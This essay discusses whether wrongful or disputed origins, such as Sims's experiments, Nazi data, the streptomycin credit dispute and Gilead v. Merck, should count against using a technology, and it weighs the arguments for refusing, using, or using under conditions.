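# Whether Wrongdoing or Disputed Credit in a Technology's Origin Should Count Against Using It

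## What the question is and how a technology's origin can be faulty

Many useful technologies have a tainted origin, meaning that someone did a serious moral wrong in making them, or that their makers did serious wrong in other parts of their lives. Ethicists, doctors and lawyers disagree about whether this is a reason not to use the technology. Much of the argument has been about medicine, especially data from Nazi doctors' experiments on prisoners, but the same reasoning is relevant to electronics, consumer goods and software.

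Suppose a woman has an obstetric fistula, a hole between the vagina and the bladder or rectum that a long obstructed labour can cause. Her surgeon offers an effective operation to close it. J. Marion Sims, a nineteenth-century American doctor, developed the operation by experimenting on enslaved African American women. In *Using the Products of Atrocities*, the legal scholar Sherry Colb asks whether anyone should hesitate to accept such surgery, and is inclined to answer no.

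The case raises three questions, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to the others. The first is whether the operation works. Surgeons can find out by following up their patients, and nothing Sims did changes the result. The clinical ethicist Lynn Gillam, writing about the Nazi experiments, warns against avoiding the moral problem by declaring that bad people must have produced bad science. In Gillam's view, the usefulness of data depends on the study's design and analysis rather than the researchers' character, and some of the Nazi data is sound enough to be useful.

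Most of the dispute is over what living people may do: whether the patient may accept the operation and whether the surgeon may offer it.

What the makers deserve is a separate question. A city could pull down a statue of Sims, and medical schools could stop teaching that he was the father of modern gynecology, without any surgeon changing technique. The women on whom Sims operated also had a part in making the treatment, and Colb suggests that their descendants should perhaps receive something like reparations to acknowledge this.

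### Five faults of origin

People object to the origins of technologies on very different grounds, and an argument with force against one fault may have none against another.

Sometimes the complaint is only that credit is in dispute, because the history leaves room to disagree about who made what. The virologist Wolfram Gerlich (2013), in *Medical Virology of Hepatitis B*, opens by crediting the geneticist Baruch Blumberg with discovering the protein that today's hepatitis B vaccine depends on, but later reports that a co-worker, Harvey Alter, found it in the blood samples.

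An inventor can also be a bad person in ways unrelated to the work. William Shockley helped invent the transistor at Bell Laboratories in 1947 and, as Physics Today recounts, later became better known for his racist views.

A technology's origin is a more serious problem when people were harmed to create it. At Willowbrook State School, a New York institution for disabled children, the pediatrician Saul Krugman infected hundreds of children with hepatitis by feeding them virus from the feces of sick children, as Mead Jasperse and Kelly (2023) recount in *Contextualizing Contemporary Research Ethics Policies and Practices in Significant Historical Events*.

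Other developers take what they need without asking. Researchers at Johns Hopkins kept and studied cancer cells from Henrietta Lacks, a Black patient in the 1950s, and sent them to laboratories around the world without her or her family's knowledge.

The wrong may also be ongoing. For anyone who thinks animal testing is wrong, as Colb does, a shampoo has this fault if the company that makes it still tests its products on animals.

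One technology can have several of these faults at once. Mead Jasperse and Kelly note that in 2013 the full genome of a strain of Lacks's cells, which were taken from her in the 1950s, appeared online. This set off a controversy about the privacy of her living descendants, who share some of that genetic information.

### What the genetic fallacy settles

A common reply to such complaints is that they commit the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by its source. In *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, Klement (2002) dates the term to about the 1920s or 1930s, when it meant confusing the logical structure of a scientific theory with the theory's history. Today it usually means evaluating a belief by how people came to hold it. In one of Klement's examples, the belief that a cat is on a mat is true if the cat is there, whether a priest or a convict holds the belief.

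The philosopher of science Maarten Boudry gives an example closer to the present subject in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (2021), published on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association. Nazi Germany was the first country to pass a public smoking ban, and German scientists were among the first to establish that smoking causes cancer. When Western countries later considered their own bans, the tobacco industry quickly brought up the Nazi precedent. This argument was worthless, because the evidence that smoking is harmful is overwhelming and would have come to light even if the Nazi party had never existed.

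Boudry treats a claim's origin as irrelevant to judging its truth only where someone has solid independent grounds for the claim. If a friend says that the CIA is tapping his phone, and he turns out to suffer from persecutory delusions, his word becomes weaker evidence. Klement notes, however, that an unreliable method leaves a belief unsupported but does not show it to be false. A magic eight-ball, the toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, is right half the time. The fistula operation's origin gives no reason to doubt that it works, since later patients provide ample independent evidence. Origin matters more for findings that nobody could decently check by repeating the experiment, such as those from the hypothermia experiments at Dachau.

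So it is a fallacy to argue that the operation cannot work because Sims was cruel, but someone can accept that it works and still think it wrong to use without committing that fallacy. A stolen bicycle rides as well as one from a shop, but whoever bought it from the thief may still have to give it back. The truth of a claim depends only on how the world is, while whether an act is right can also depend on history, including who suffered to make the act possible and what the person acting owes them.

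Farahani and Janhonen (2024), in *Indignity of Nazi data*, use this distinction against the pragmatist argument that numbers are morally neutral and that treating a dataset as untouchable is futile. They call the argument a straw man because the objectors consider the use of the data unethical, not the data themselves.

The smoking ban can mislead here, because a ban is a practice as well as the result of a belief, and its Nazi origin still doesn't seem to count against it. But in Boudry's telling, nobody suffered so that Germans could learn about tobacco, so the example is much more like Shockley's transistor than Krugman's experiments.

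All this leaves open whether a bad history ever makes using a technology wrong. *The 'Ethical' COVID-19 Vaccine is the One that Preserves Lives*, a paper on religious and moral objections to the vaccines, discusses research with tissue from aborted fetuses and argues that, under current codes of research ethics, a causal link to past unethical practices is not enough to make present research unethical. That seems right, though it doesn't settle the question. Someone who objects to the use has to explain what, beyond causation, connects the old wrong to the new act.

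### Three ways a fault could count

If the objector can name such a connection, the technology's origin might work as a veto, so that no benefit, however large, makes the use acceptable. The broadest veto is the purity standard, the rule that a technology is acceptable only if its origin is free of serious wrong. The origin might instead be a reason against the use that a large enough benefit outweighs. Or it might leave people free to use the technology but give them duties when they do, such as acknowledging or compensating the victims.

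These three views have different implications for two imaginary patients, one who will die without the tainted treatment and one who could have a clean alternative that works nearly as well. If the origin is a veto, both must refuse the treatment. If it is a reason against use that can be outweighed, the dying patient should accept and the other should probably take the alternative. If it is a source of duties, both may accept, but whoever does so takes on an obligation.

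Kenneth Kirkwood, in *When Research Serves Good Purposes*, treats origin mainly as something to weigh against the benefits of use. He wants researchers to ask who created the data, who would gain from its use and how much benefit would follow. To justify its use, research by oppressors must offer a much higher marginal benefit than records kept by fellow victims, such as the Jewish physicians who documented starvation in the Warsaw Ghetto. Gillam focuses on duties, some of which society must meet before the data is used. Society owes victims recognition, a serious effort to punish the perpetrators, compensation and a refusal to forget. If it has broadly met those duties, Gillam thinks using the data for some good might be permissible, provided that the users are open about the source and condemn it.

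### Four ideas the argument needs

Complicity is sharing responsibility for another's wrong by contributing to it, encouraging it or endorsing it. Bazargan-Forward (2017) explains in *Complicity* that, in Anglo-American criminal law, an accomplice intentionally aids or encourages the person who commits a crime and so becomes liable for that same crime. The philosopher Christopher Kutz holds that intending to participate can be enough, even if the person doesn't causally contribute. Neither account easily fits a patient born long after Sims died, so a charge of complicity against her would have to rest on endorsement.

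Benefiting from wrongdoing means gaining from a wrong that one did not commit or assist. In *Benefiting from the Wrong-doing of Others*, Goodin and Barry argue that even innocent beneficiaries should give up such gains. Their running example is a man of fifty who discovers that his father bribed an official to get him into Harvard. They exclude benefits that merely happen to follow from a wrong. Goodin and Pasternak acknowledge in *Intending to Benefit from Wrongdoing* that other philosophers think mere beneficiaries need not give up anything.

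The deterrence argument is that refusing to use what wrongdoing produced makes future wrongdoing less likely. Owen Schaefer, in a comment on Gillam's essay, compares it to the American rule that keeps improperly obtained evidence out of court. Courts apply that rule to discourage later abuses, generally without asking how much good the evidence would have done in the case.

A wrong was necessary if, without it, the benefit would be missing or would have come much later. Hepatitis B shows why one should check. In 1971 Krugman reported an attempt at a vaccine made by diluting and boiling infected serum. He injected it into disabled children and then exposed them to the live virus. It protected 8 of 14 children, according to *Hepatitis B vaccines*, a German-language history, which also records that Blumberg had already applied, in October 1969, for a patent on a vaccine made from the purified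 protein. Gerlich judges Krugman's trial inconclusive because the preparation was so crude, and credits later experiments on chimpanzees with proving Blumberg's idea. Today's vaccine may therefore owe little to Krugman's injections, though it is hard to rule out that his result sped up other people's work.

### Refuse, use, or use under conditions

People who would refuse a tainted technology often argue that using it makes them complicit in the original wrong. According to *Religious Concerns About COVID-19 Vaccines*, people who accept that users share in that wrong cannot use the material at all, while people who reject this can use it subject to certain stipulations. This division seems too sharp, because Catholic ethics takes complicity seriously but also recognises degrees of it. Farahani and Janhonen point out that the Vatican judged taking a COVID-19 vaccine remote enough from abortion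 to be acceptable.

At the other end, *The ‘Ethical’ COVID-19 Vaccine is the One that Preserves Lives* argues that benefiting from past unethical research is acceptable, and even required, when the benefits of current research are valuable enough.

A position between these allows use under conditions, but the conditions vary so much that some people who hold it have more in common with those who refuse use than with one another. The American Medical Association (AMA) tells doctors that data from cruel and inhumane experiments should "virtually never be published." It allows a rare exception when rigorous analysis has validated the data, no other data of the kind exist, and people would certainly die without the knowledge. Gillam asks for openness and condemnation but does not require that lives be at stake.

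The three positions differ on the moral questions of whether a user takes part in the wrong and whether a person who gains from it owes the victims anything. They also differ on whether the wrong was needed, whether its results are reliable, and whether accepting them encourages anyone to do the same, which are questions of evidence.

It also matters a good deal whether the wrong has stopped. Colb would allow the fistula operation because experiments on enslaved people are now illegal, and having the surgery neither pays for more of them nor suggests that they were permissible. But Colb, a vegan, will not buy soap tested on animals, because the money goes to companies that are still running the tests.

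## Disputed credit: who is owed the reward, and whether users should care

A patient who takes a drug whose discoverer never got proper credit is usually not paying for further harm, unlike someone who buys the soap that Colb refuses. The discoverer has a grievance against particular people, such as a rival who claimed the work, an employer who kept the royalties or a committee that gave the prize to someone else. Those people can share the money or correct the record. Refusing the drug would do neither, and the patient would stay ill.

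There is a good case that disputed credit bears on who deserves reward and honour, not on whether to use the result. Someone can hold this view and still think that taking another person's credit is a serious wrong. But the view assumes that disputes among makers have little effect on users, which needs checking against real cases.

### Streptomycin

In the late 1930s Selman Waksman, a soil microbiologist at Rutgers University, began screening soil bacteria on a large scale for substances that kill other microbes. By 1943 Albert Schatz, a doctoral student in his laboratory, had isolated streptomycin (Henry, *Etymologia*, 2019). Doctors at the Mayo Clinic then showed that it worked against tuberculosis. Before then, according to The Independent's obituary of Schatz, patients either died or endured long stays in remote sanatoria.

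Waksman patented the drug and assigned the royalties to a Rutgers foundation, which paid a fifth of them back to him. Schatz, who received nothing, sued. New Jersey Digital Highway's *The Schatz v. Waksman Lawsuit*, a guide to the court papers, notes that Schatz put the payments to Waksman at $380,000. Waksman answered that the discovery came from a screening programme he had built before Schatz joined the laboratory. His defenders have since added that the decisive test was routine and that any of several students might have run it.

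The two sides settled in December 1950. Waksman acknowledged that Schatz was "entitled to credit legally and scientifically as co-discoverer of streptomycin," and Schatz withdrew a charge of "fraud and duress," as Time reported that winter. They also divided Waksman's fifth of the royalties:

| Recipient | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Rutgers foundation | 80% | 80% |
| Waksman | 20% | 10% |
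| Schatz | none | 3% |
| Fourteen other scientists | none | 7% between them |

Schatz also received a flat $125,000 for foreign sales, and twelve laboratory workers got bonuses, among them the widow of a man who had washed the dishes. Time put the foundation's share at about $500,000 a year. Hektoen International (2021) gives Rutgers's share as 80 percent of the royalties. If the foundation's $500,000 was that 80 percent, total royalties were about $625,000 a year and Schatz's share was about $19,000.

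The settlement made no difference to tuberculosis patients, because it left the total royalty unchanged and so gave manufacturers no reason to change their prices. Once it was in place, a patient who refused streptomycin out of sympathy for Schatz would have slightly reduced his royalties.

The settlement didn't end the argument over honour. In 1952 the Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine went to Waksman alone. Schatz, by then teaching at an agricultural college in Pennsylvania, protested, and the Nobel committee told the college that nobody it consulted had proposed him. Other scientists were unsympathetic. Albert Sabin, who later developed the oral polio vaccine, said Schatz was behaving like "an ungrateful, spoiled, immature child," according to Haverford College's *Scientist was cheated out of recognition, book says*. Nobel rules forbid changing an award once it is made. Schatz's wife,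 Vivian, recalled a compromise of sorts, in which the citation honoured Waksman for studies "that have led to the discovery" of the drug.

Henry writes that Schatz now gets much of the credit, though *What's in a Name?*, a review of how antimicrobial drugs got their names, still describes the discovery as controversial. Doctors' use of streptomycin has also changed, but for reasons unrelated to who discovered it. It became a secondary treatment after bacteria developed resistance to it. *Reviving Old Antibiotics* reports that it is regaining popularity because microbes have become more resistant to other antibiotics, and that doctors also use it where they can't afford more expensive drugs.

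### Rosalind Franklin and the structure of DNA

The dispute over credit for DNA's structure has been almost entirely about honour, because nobody collected royalties on the double helix. Nature published three papers on the structure on April 25, 1953. Why Evolution Is True's *Cobb and Comfort on Rosalind Franklin’s contributions* (2023) lists them: one by James Watson and Francis Crick at Cambridge, one by Maurice Wilkins and two colleagues at King's College London, and one by Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling, also at King's. Watson, Crick and Wilkins shared a Nobel Prize in 1962, four years after Franklin died.

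In the popular version, Watson saw the answer when someone showed him one of Franklin's X-ray images, and he and Crick then used stolen data to beat her to the structure. The medical historian Howard Markel, who holds a strong form of this view, told IFLScience that Watson and Crick "absolutely would not" have worked out the structure without Franklin's data, and described a long campaign to hide how much they owed her.

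In 2023, the zoologist Matthew Cobb and the historian Nathaniel Comfort revised the account of Franklin's role. They used a letter that historians had overlooked and an unpublished news article, both written in 1953, according to the University of Manchester's *Rosalind Franklin’s contribution to the discovery of DNA structure highlighted* (2023). In *What Rosalind Franklin truly contributed* (2023), Cobb and Comfort call Franklin "an equal member of a quartet who solved the double helix." They write that she and Wilkins were half of the team that posed the scientific question, took important early steps, provided crucial data and verified the result. They also reject the idea that she failed to understand her own results.

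This does not clear Watson and Crick entirely. AP's *Rosalind Franklin’s role in DNA discovery gets a new twist* (2023) reports that, according to the historians, the pair did rely on research from Franklin and her laboratory without permission. Science News' *What was Rosalind Franklin’s true role* emphasizes instead that the new evidence suggests nobody stole the data and Franklin knowingly collaborated. Both could be right if Franklin knew the two groups were exchanging results but nobody asked her about these particular ones. How much she knew is hard to settle from a letter and an unpublished article, even with the other evidence.

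Whichever account is correct, a laboratory looking for a mutation in a tumour relies on the same DNA structure and gets the same answer. Textbooks and museum labels should change if they have the story wrong. Cobb and Comfort say that some of the subtler forms of sexism Franklin faced are still present in science, which is a good reason to get the history right but hardly a reason to stop sequencing DNA.

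### Why scientists care so much about being first

Schatz was legally recognized as a co-discoverer and still fought over the Nobel Prize. In *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957), the sociologist Robert Merton argued that such quarrels come more from the values of science than from the vanity of scientists. Scientists give away their findings by publishing them, so recognition for being first is almost the only thing they can still own. Merton pointed out that friends and colleagues with nothing to gain often take up a discoverer's cause, which would be surprising if vanity were the only cause of these disputes.

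Science gives nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever finishes first, even if a rival who worked just as hard finishes a week later. Philosophers call this the priority rule. It looks unfair as a reward for effort, but Michael Strevens defends it in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) as a reward for what each person adds. Society gains a lot from the first discovery of a fact and very little from the second.

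The rule also affects which projects scientists choose. Suppose twenty people are already pursuing the most promising approach to a problem. A newcomer who joins them will probably see someone else get the credit, so the newcomer may do better to choose a less promising approach that only two people are pursuing. If the first approach then fails, society is better off because somebody tried the second.

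Scientific credit goes to whoever makes a discovery first, even by a few weeks, so disputes over it are bitter for scientists but fairly unimportant for everyone else. According to IFLScience, Watson and Crick themselves believed that Franklin "would have figured it out in a few weeks." If they were right, those weeks decided who became famous, but biologists would have had the structure of DNA by the summer of 1953 at the latest even without Watson and Crick.

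### How small the disputed share is

Inventors and their employers keep only a small part of what an invention is worth, so a dispute among them is usually over a share of that small part. The best-known estimate of how much they keep comes from the economist William Nordhaus. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004) summarises his method. A cheaper way of making something can lower prices for buyers or raise profits for the producer, and Nordhaus set out to measure the producer's gain, meaning profits above the normal return for investment and risk.

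Nordhaus concluded that innovators capture about 2.2 percent of the total value of their innovations. His figure depends mainly on two quantities, which he estimated for American businesses outside farming since the Second World War. Innovators captured 7 percent of the benefit in the first year, and those extra profits then shrank by 20 percent a year as patents expired and competitors copied the product or improved on it.

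A simplified calculation gives an idea of how 7 percent shrinks to 2.2. Suppose that an innovation is worth the same amount, *B*, to society every year for ever, and that future benefits count for less at a yearly discount rate *r*. The total value is then *B/r*. The innovator's income starts at 0.07*B* and falls by 20 percent a year, so it is worth 0.07*B*/(*r* + 0.20). Dividing the second by the first gives the innovator's share:

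0.07 × *r* / (*r* + 0.20)

At a discount rate of 9 percent, chosen here to match Nordhaus's result, the share is about 2.2 percent. At 5 percent, it is 1.4 percent, because the public's benefits in the distant future count for more.

If an innovation were worth $1 billion to society, the innovators as a group would get $22 million and everyone else would get $978 million. If the innovators' part were divided like the streptomycin royalties, the fifth that Waksman originally received would be $4.4 million. The 3 percent that Schatz received in the settlement would be $660,000, or about 0.07 percent of the $1 billion.

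These are not estimates for streptomycin, whose manufacturers made profits as well as paying royalties. Nordhaus's figure is also an average over different industries. According to the NBER summary, drug companies with strong patents may keep a large fraction of the gains, while almost nobody profits from better weather forecasting. But even if innovators kept 30 percent of a drug's value, a 3 percent share of that would be less than 1 percent of the total.

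A claim to a small share of an invention's benefit can still be large and justified. The money would matter a good deal to the person who didn't get it, and the recognition might matter more. But because the disputed share is small compared with the whole benefit, refusing to use the invention seems a very wasteful form of protest. People who feel strongly about the inventor's treatment would do better to contribute to the legal fees.

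### Gilead v. Merck

Courts can also take away a reward while leaving the product in use. In *Gilead v. Merck*, an American dispute over hepatitis C drugs, Merck lost a $200 million award because of its misconduct, and patients kept taking the drugs.

The drugs were Sovaldi and Harvoni, which Gilead sells and which cure over 90 percent of patients, according to domain-b's *Merck wins $2.54 bn in royalties in patent lawsuit* (2016). The older treatment with interferon injections caused fevers, chills and headaches, and cured only about 40 percent of the people who managed to complete it.

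Judge Taranto's 2018 opinion in *Gilead Sciences, Inc. v. Merck & Co., Inc.* traces the dispute to 2002, when Merck's patent applications covered a very large family of possible compounds. Pharmasset, a smaller company that Gilead later bought, read one of the applications looking for "loopholes," and its chemist Jeremy Clark then proposed the compound that led to sofosbuvir, the active ingredient in both drugs.

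In 2004 Merck was considering a deal with Pharmasset, which agreed to reveal the compound's structure on a conference call on the condition that nobody on the call be involved in Merck's hepatitis C patents. Merck had Philippe Durette, the attorney handling those patents, join anyway, and kept him on the patent work afterwards. In February 2005, a month after Pharmasset's patent application became public, Durette rewrote Merck's claims to focus on compounds like Pharmasset's. When Gilead's lawyers questioned him under oath ten years later, he denied having been on the call.

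A jury found Merck's patents valid in 2016 and awarded it $200 million. Merck had asked for far more, 10 percent of $23.1 billion in American sales, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gilead owes Merck $200 million in damages over drug patents, jury finds* (2016). The trial judge, Beth Labson Freeman, then threw out the award under the doctrine of unclean hands, which lets a court refuse to help someone who has acted in bad faith in the matter before it. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for American patent cases, upheld her decision in 2018. The Supreme Court refused to hear Merck's appeal in January 2019, as Wolfe and Hurley (2019) reported for Reuters.

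The unclean hands doctrine applies only when the misconduct has an "immediate and necessary relation" to what the party is asking the court to do. Freeman's ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Regarding Non-Jury Legal Issues* (2016), quotes an earlier case in which the judges said that what matters about a claimant's hands is whether he "dirtied them in acquiring the right he now asserts." Without this limit, a careless driver could avoid paying an injured pedestrian by proving that the pedestrian had beaten his wife before leaving home. Freeman also had to weigh Merck's conduct against Gilead's, because Gilead had conceded that it infringed the patents if they were valid.

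The courts never found that Clark, and not Merck, was the true inventor. Gilead had argued that Merck took the invention from Clark, but under the verdict form, the jury was to decide that only if it first found that the patents failed to describe the invention properly or to explain how to make and use it. The jury found no such failure, so it did not decide the question, and the appeals court left the patents' validity alone. Merck lost only the power to enforce them against Gilead. Gilead kept the money, which was about 1 percent of one year's worldwide sales of the two drugs, and patients got none of it.

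Patent disputes can do more harm to users than this one did. In 2013, Idenix sued Gilead to block the launch of Sovaldi, a cure for hepatitis C, as Fortune (2016) recounts. Had it succeeded, patients might have waited longer for the cure. Regulators approved Sovaldi that December, and the case became one about money. Merck, which had bought Idenix, won $2.54 billion from a jury in 2016 but later lost the award. FDAnews' *Supreme Court Rejects Merck’s Appeal for $2.5 Billion Patent Verdict Reinstatement* (2021) reports that its attempts to get the money back failed. Disputed ownership is much less dangerous to users when courts make the loser pay than when they take the product off the market.

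### Renamed diseases and withdrawn honours

Doctors have made the same separation when the problem was a person's character or politics. Friedrich Wegener, a German pathologist who joined the Nazi party, described a disease of the blood vessels in the 1930s that doctors long called Wegener's granulomatosis. The American College of Chest Physicians gave him a prize in 1989 but withdrew it after learning about his past. In 2011 American and European medical societies renamed the disease granulomatosis with polyangiitis. Patients kept the same diagnosis and continued taking the same drugs.

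Credit was also in doubt for Reiter's syndrome, now usually called reactive arthritis. Hans Reiter was a senior Nazi health official implicated in typhus experiments on prisoners at Buchenwald. He described the condition in 1916, but so did two French doctors, Noël Fiessinger and Edgar Leroy. Reiter's name could therefore have been dropped on grounds of fairness alone.

In 2019 Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York stripped Watson of his honorary titles after he repeated his claims that genes explain differences in average intelligence between Black and white people, but the laboratory continued to work with the double helix.

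Honours are easier to withdraw than treatments, partly because withdrawing them causes little disruption. Doctors have to learn a new name and, for some years, search for older papers under the old one. Another reason is that a prize or an eponym exists to honour someone, so keeping it means continuing to honour them. Doctors prescribe drugs to treat patients, which they can do even if they despise the person who discovered the drug.

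### When a user has reason to care

Users sometimes pay the wrong person. In 1898 an American medical editorial, *The Patent on Antitoxin*, accused Emil Behring of a "disposition to assume credit for the labors of others" after he obtained a patent as the inventor of diphtheria antitoxin. If the accusation was fair, every sale under the patent rewarded him for other people's work. British scientists complained similarly about penicillin after the Second World War. Merck and the American researcher Andrew Moyer had filed patents on ways of producing it, and *The Discovery of Penicillin* records that the British then faced royalties for a discovery made in their own country.

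This harm is real, but a doctor with a sick child to treat can do little about it by refusing to buy. People who can challenge the patent or sue for a share, as Schatz did, are able to do something about it. Buyers have more of a choice when someone else makes an equally good product. A Dutch company, NG&SF, had developed penicillin with its own mould and production methods, which kept it out of the patent dispute, and its sales eventually helped to increase supply and lower prices. Anyone who objected to the American patents could have bought from the Dutch and lost nothing. Disputed credit can therefore give a buyer a reason to choose one supplier over another, but it is a weak reason and is easily outweighed if the alternative is worse.

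In the long run, users could also lose inventions if senior scientists habitually take credit from junior ones, because talented people may leave or keep their best ideas to themselves. Merton's account makes this plausible, since recognition is much of what scientists work for. Authors whose books developers used to train AI models make a related complaint. It's also hard to rely on the victims to put things right. Sabin's remark suggests how the profession treated a junior scientist who spoke up, and Schatz was unusual in getting as far as he did.

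The danger is a good argument for better authorship rules and for universities to share royalties before anyone sues, but a much weaker one for a boycott by users. A professor deciding whose name goes first on a paper is thinking about colleagues and prize committees, and would hardly notice that a few patients had refused a drug. Large buyers and funders have more influence. A foundation can require a record of who did what as a condition of a research grant, without depriving anyone of the results.

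Finally, someone who lies about who made a thing may also be lying about what it does. This worry is reasonable, and it bears directly on whether to use the thing. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a new drug is useless, then learns that its maker lied about who discovered it. If makers of useless drugs are three times as likely to tell such a lie as makers of good ones, the chance that the drug is useless rises to 25 percent, which could easily be enough to put the buyer off.

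Then an independent trial finds that the drug works. If trials give this result for 90 percent of effective drugs and 5 percent of useless ones, the chance that the drug is useless falls to just under 2 percent. If the maker had been honest, it would have fallen to about 0.6 percent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a good test can far outweigh the evidence from a person's character without making it irrelevant.

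Streptomycin had independent support early on, because it was tested by doctors at the Mayo Clinic, who had no part in the quarrel at Rutgers. Durette's false testimony was even less of a reason for patients to worry, since he worked for Merck and the drugs were Gilead's. The suspicion is most reasonable with something like a food supplement whose seller stole the formula and is the only person to have tested it.

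## The case for refusing what came from wrongdoing

Refusing a drug does little for a scientist whose colleagues took the credit. But some doctors, philosophers and survivors think nobody should use a result if people suffered or died to produce it. *Release of data from unethical experiments* (AMA, 2022) records that in 1997 the American Medical Association's House of Delegates asked for a rule forbidding any material, including books and atlases, that came from violations of the Nuremberg Code of medical ethics. The AMA's guidance is slightly weaker because it allows rare exceptions.

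Most of the written case for refusal is about Nazi experiments, which philosophers have argued over since at least the 1980s. In 1986 the Canadian philosophy journal *Dialogue* published Robert Martin's *Using Nazi Scientific Data* and, directly after it, Arthur Schafer's *On Using Nazi Data: The Case Against*. People who favour refusal often make several arguments without separating them, and only some of these would rule out use however large the benefit. In 1988 an American government agency had to decide whether to use such data.

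### The phosgene decision

The US Environmental Protection Agency was considering air pollution rules for phosgene, a toxic gas used to make plastics and pesticides. American factories produced about a billion pounds of it a year. Phosgene makes the lungs fill with fluid, and the agency wanted to know what different doses would do to people living near the plants. The lawyer Baruch Cohen writes in *The Ethics Of Using Medical Data From Nazi Experiments* that the agency had relied on animal experiments until then.

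In its draft study for the agency, the consulting firm ICF-Clement used a wartime experiment on people. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, feared that the Allies would use phosgene gas in Africa and ordered a doctor named Bickenbach to find a way to protect German troops. Bickenbach exposed prisoners to the gas at a fort near Strasbourg. Cohen says there were 52, all French, and that four died. Time put the number at 40.

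The draft mentioned experiments on "prisoners of war." The phrase bothered several EPA scientists, who looked for the source and found that the Nazis had done the experiments (Sholiton, *Scientists Debate The Use Of Tainted Data From The Nazis*, Detroit Jewish News, 1989). Twenty-two EPA scientists wrote to the agency's head, Lee Thomas, to protest. Some argued that using such data "debases us all" and gives the experiments legitimacy. Thomas barred the data from the report and set up a committee of senior scientists to write a policy for similar cases.

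According to Cohen, Thomas's own reasons were more practical. He thought using the data would be "stupid" because the agency would face criticism, and because similar information was available from animal experiments and from the medical records of workers who had accidentally breathed the gas.

How much the agency gave up by refusing the data is unclear. Bickenbach's report left out the prisoners' sex and weight and did not explain how he had measured the fluid in their lungs. Todd Thorslund of ICF-Clement replied that phosgene is so toxic that the dose in the air is what matters. He added that results from sick prisoners would lead to cautious limits, which would suit an agency worried about vulnerable people. Cohen thinks Thomas decided wrongly, but concedes that nobody knows whether the data would have changed the estimated effect of a given dose.

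Michael Zimmerman, a biologist at Oberlin College, asked whether research should start from scratch if the data could save a factory worker's life. But regulators who have only animal data usually set a stricter limit, often by a factor of ten, in case people are more sensitive than the animals. If the EPA did this, refusing the data may have cost manufacturers some money without endangering people living near their plants, unless people were so sensitive to phosgene that even the extra margin was too small.

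### Using the victims a second time

One argument for refusal is that later researchers repeat part of the original wrong:

1. The experimenters treated the prisoners as research material, without their consent.
2. Anyone who uses the results treats them as research material again, still without their consent.
3. Treating people in this way is wrong, however much good comes of it.
4. So using the results is wrong.

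Farahani and Janhonen present this as an extension of Kant's ethics, which forbids treating a person merely as a means. They write that later research arguably treats the victims as resources that are "not yet fully tapped-out." Cohen worries that the victims would become "our retrospective guinea pigs." If the argument works, it supports a veto, because the third premise does not allow benefits to count.

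People who favour using the data sometimes reply that saving lives would give the victims' deaths a purpose. This is a poor reply because, as Farahani and Janhonen point out, it means again measuring the victims by their usefulness to others, much as the experimenters did.

A more serious difficulty is that most of the victims are dead. Epicurus taught that nothing can be bad for someone who no longer exists. If he was right, a doctor who reads a table of measurements today can't wrong a man who froze to death in 1942. But most people think that breaking a promise to a dying friend wrongs the friend, and courts carry out the wishes people leave in their wills. This is plausibly because people care about what happens after their deaths, including to their children and their reputations, and others can still act against those wishes once the person has died.

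So people can probably wrong the dead, but it's harder to show that using the data wrongs them. The person who breaks the promise knows what the friend wanted, but nobody knows what most of the murdered prisoners would have wanted done with the records. Some might have wanted them burned, and others might have been glad if the records saved a child. The lack of consent isn't enough on its own either, since historians study plague deaths from parish burial registers without permission and few people think this exploits the dead.

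Cohen offers a harder case, in which a doctor kills a dying donor by cutting out his heart, and another patient will die without a transplant. Transplanting the heart plainly uses the victim's body without consent, but Cohen thinks surgeons must do it anyway, and that withholding the heart would be "tantamount to murder." Anyone who agrees must give up the premise that a second use is wrong however much good it does.

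When the victims have died, the argument still gives a reason to prefer another source where there is one, but it does not rule out using what came from the wrongdoing.

### What survivors can demand

Many survivors of Nazi experiments have objected to the use of the results. Sara Seiler Vigorito was three when she arrived at Auschwitz with her twin sister. Josef Mengele, a camp doctor who experimented on twins, kept the two girls in a wooden cage for a year, and her sister died from repeated injections into the spine. Vigorito disliked the word "data" and said that she was Mengele's living data.

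Quinn (2018), in *Dignity, Justice, and the Nazi Data Debate*, takes up this claim and argues that to use the data is to use the survivors. Farahani and Janhonen's account of the book suggests an argument like this:

1. A person's dignity depends on having control over his or her own life, and the experiments took that control away.
2. Control over the data helps to restore the victims' dignity, and use without their permission threatens it again.
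3. Other people should help to restore that dignity and not damage it further.
4. So the victims, or relatives and other representatives acting for them, should decide what happens to the data.

Quinn prefers this idea of dignity to Kant's because Kant's doesn't fit what survivors say about the harm. If everyone has dignity unconditionally, the Nazis could not have taken any of it. But Quinn's idea awkwardly implies that a prisoner or a person with paralysis has less dignity than other people. The conclusion doesn't depend on this idea of dignity, because someone can believe that all people have equal dignity and still think that respecting Vigorito means letting her decide what happens to records that Mengele obtained by torturing her. Researchers already need consent from the living people they study.

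Control is also different from a ban. Under Quinn's argument, particular people can veto the use of the data, but they may choose to allow it.

Holocaust survivors disagree about what should happen to the data from Nazi experiments. PBS, the American public broadcaster, published several survivors' objections in 2000. Gisela Konopka, who survived a concentration camp, wanted the data "thrown to the winds and forgotten." Eva Mozes Kor, one of the twins Mengele experimented on, wanted the living twins to have copies of their data. She wanted the records of the dead shredded and put in a transparent monument, so that everyone could see they existed but nobody could use them. PBS's *Holocaust on Trial* also notes that some survivors of the twin experiments want the results put to use.

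Kor's plan deals well with disagreement among the living when each person's records are separate, but not when an average or a graph combines measurements from many people. If everyone must agree, a single refusal prevents use. If each survivor independently had a 90 percent chance of saying yes, twenty survivors would all agree only about 12 percent of the time, and a hundred about once in 38,000 times. A majority vote would make use more likely, but it would let some survivors give permission on behalf of others who object.

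Probably no survivor has the authority to do that. Kor later decided to publicly forgive a former Auschwitz doctor, and told JTA, a Jewish news agency, that no one could give her the power to forgive or take it away. On this view, each victim can forgive only for herself, and the same seems true of permission to use data. Kor went further in her plan for the records of the dead, deciding for people whose wishes she mostly couldn't know.

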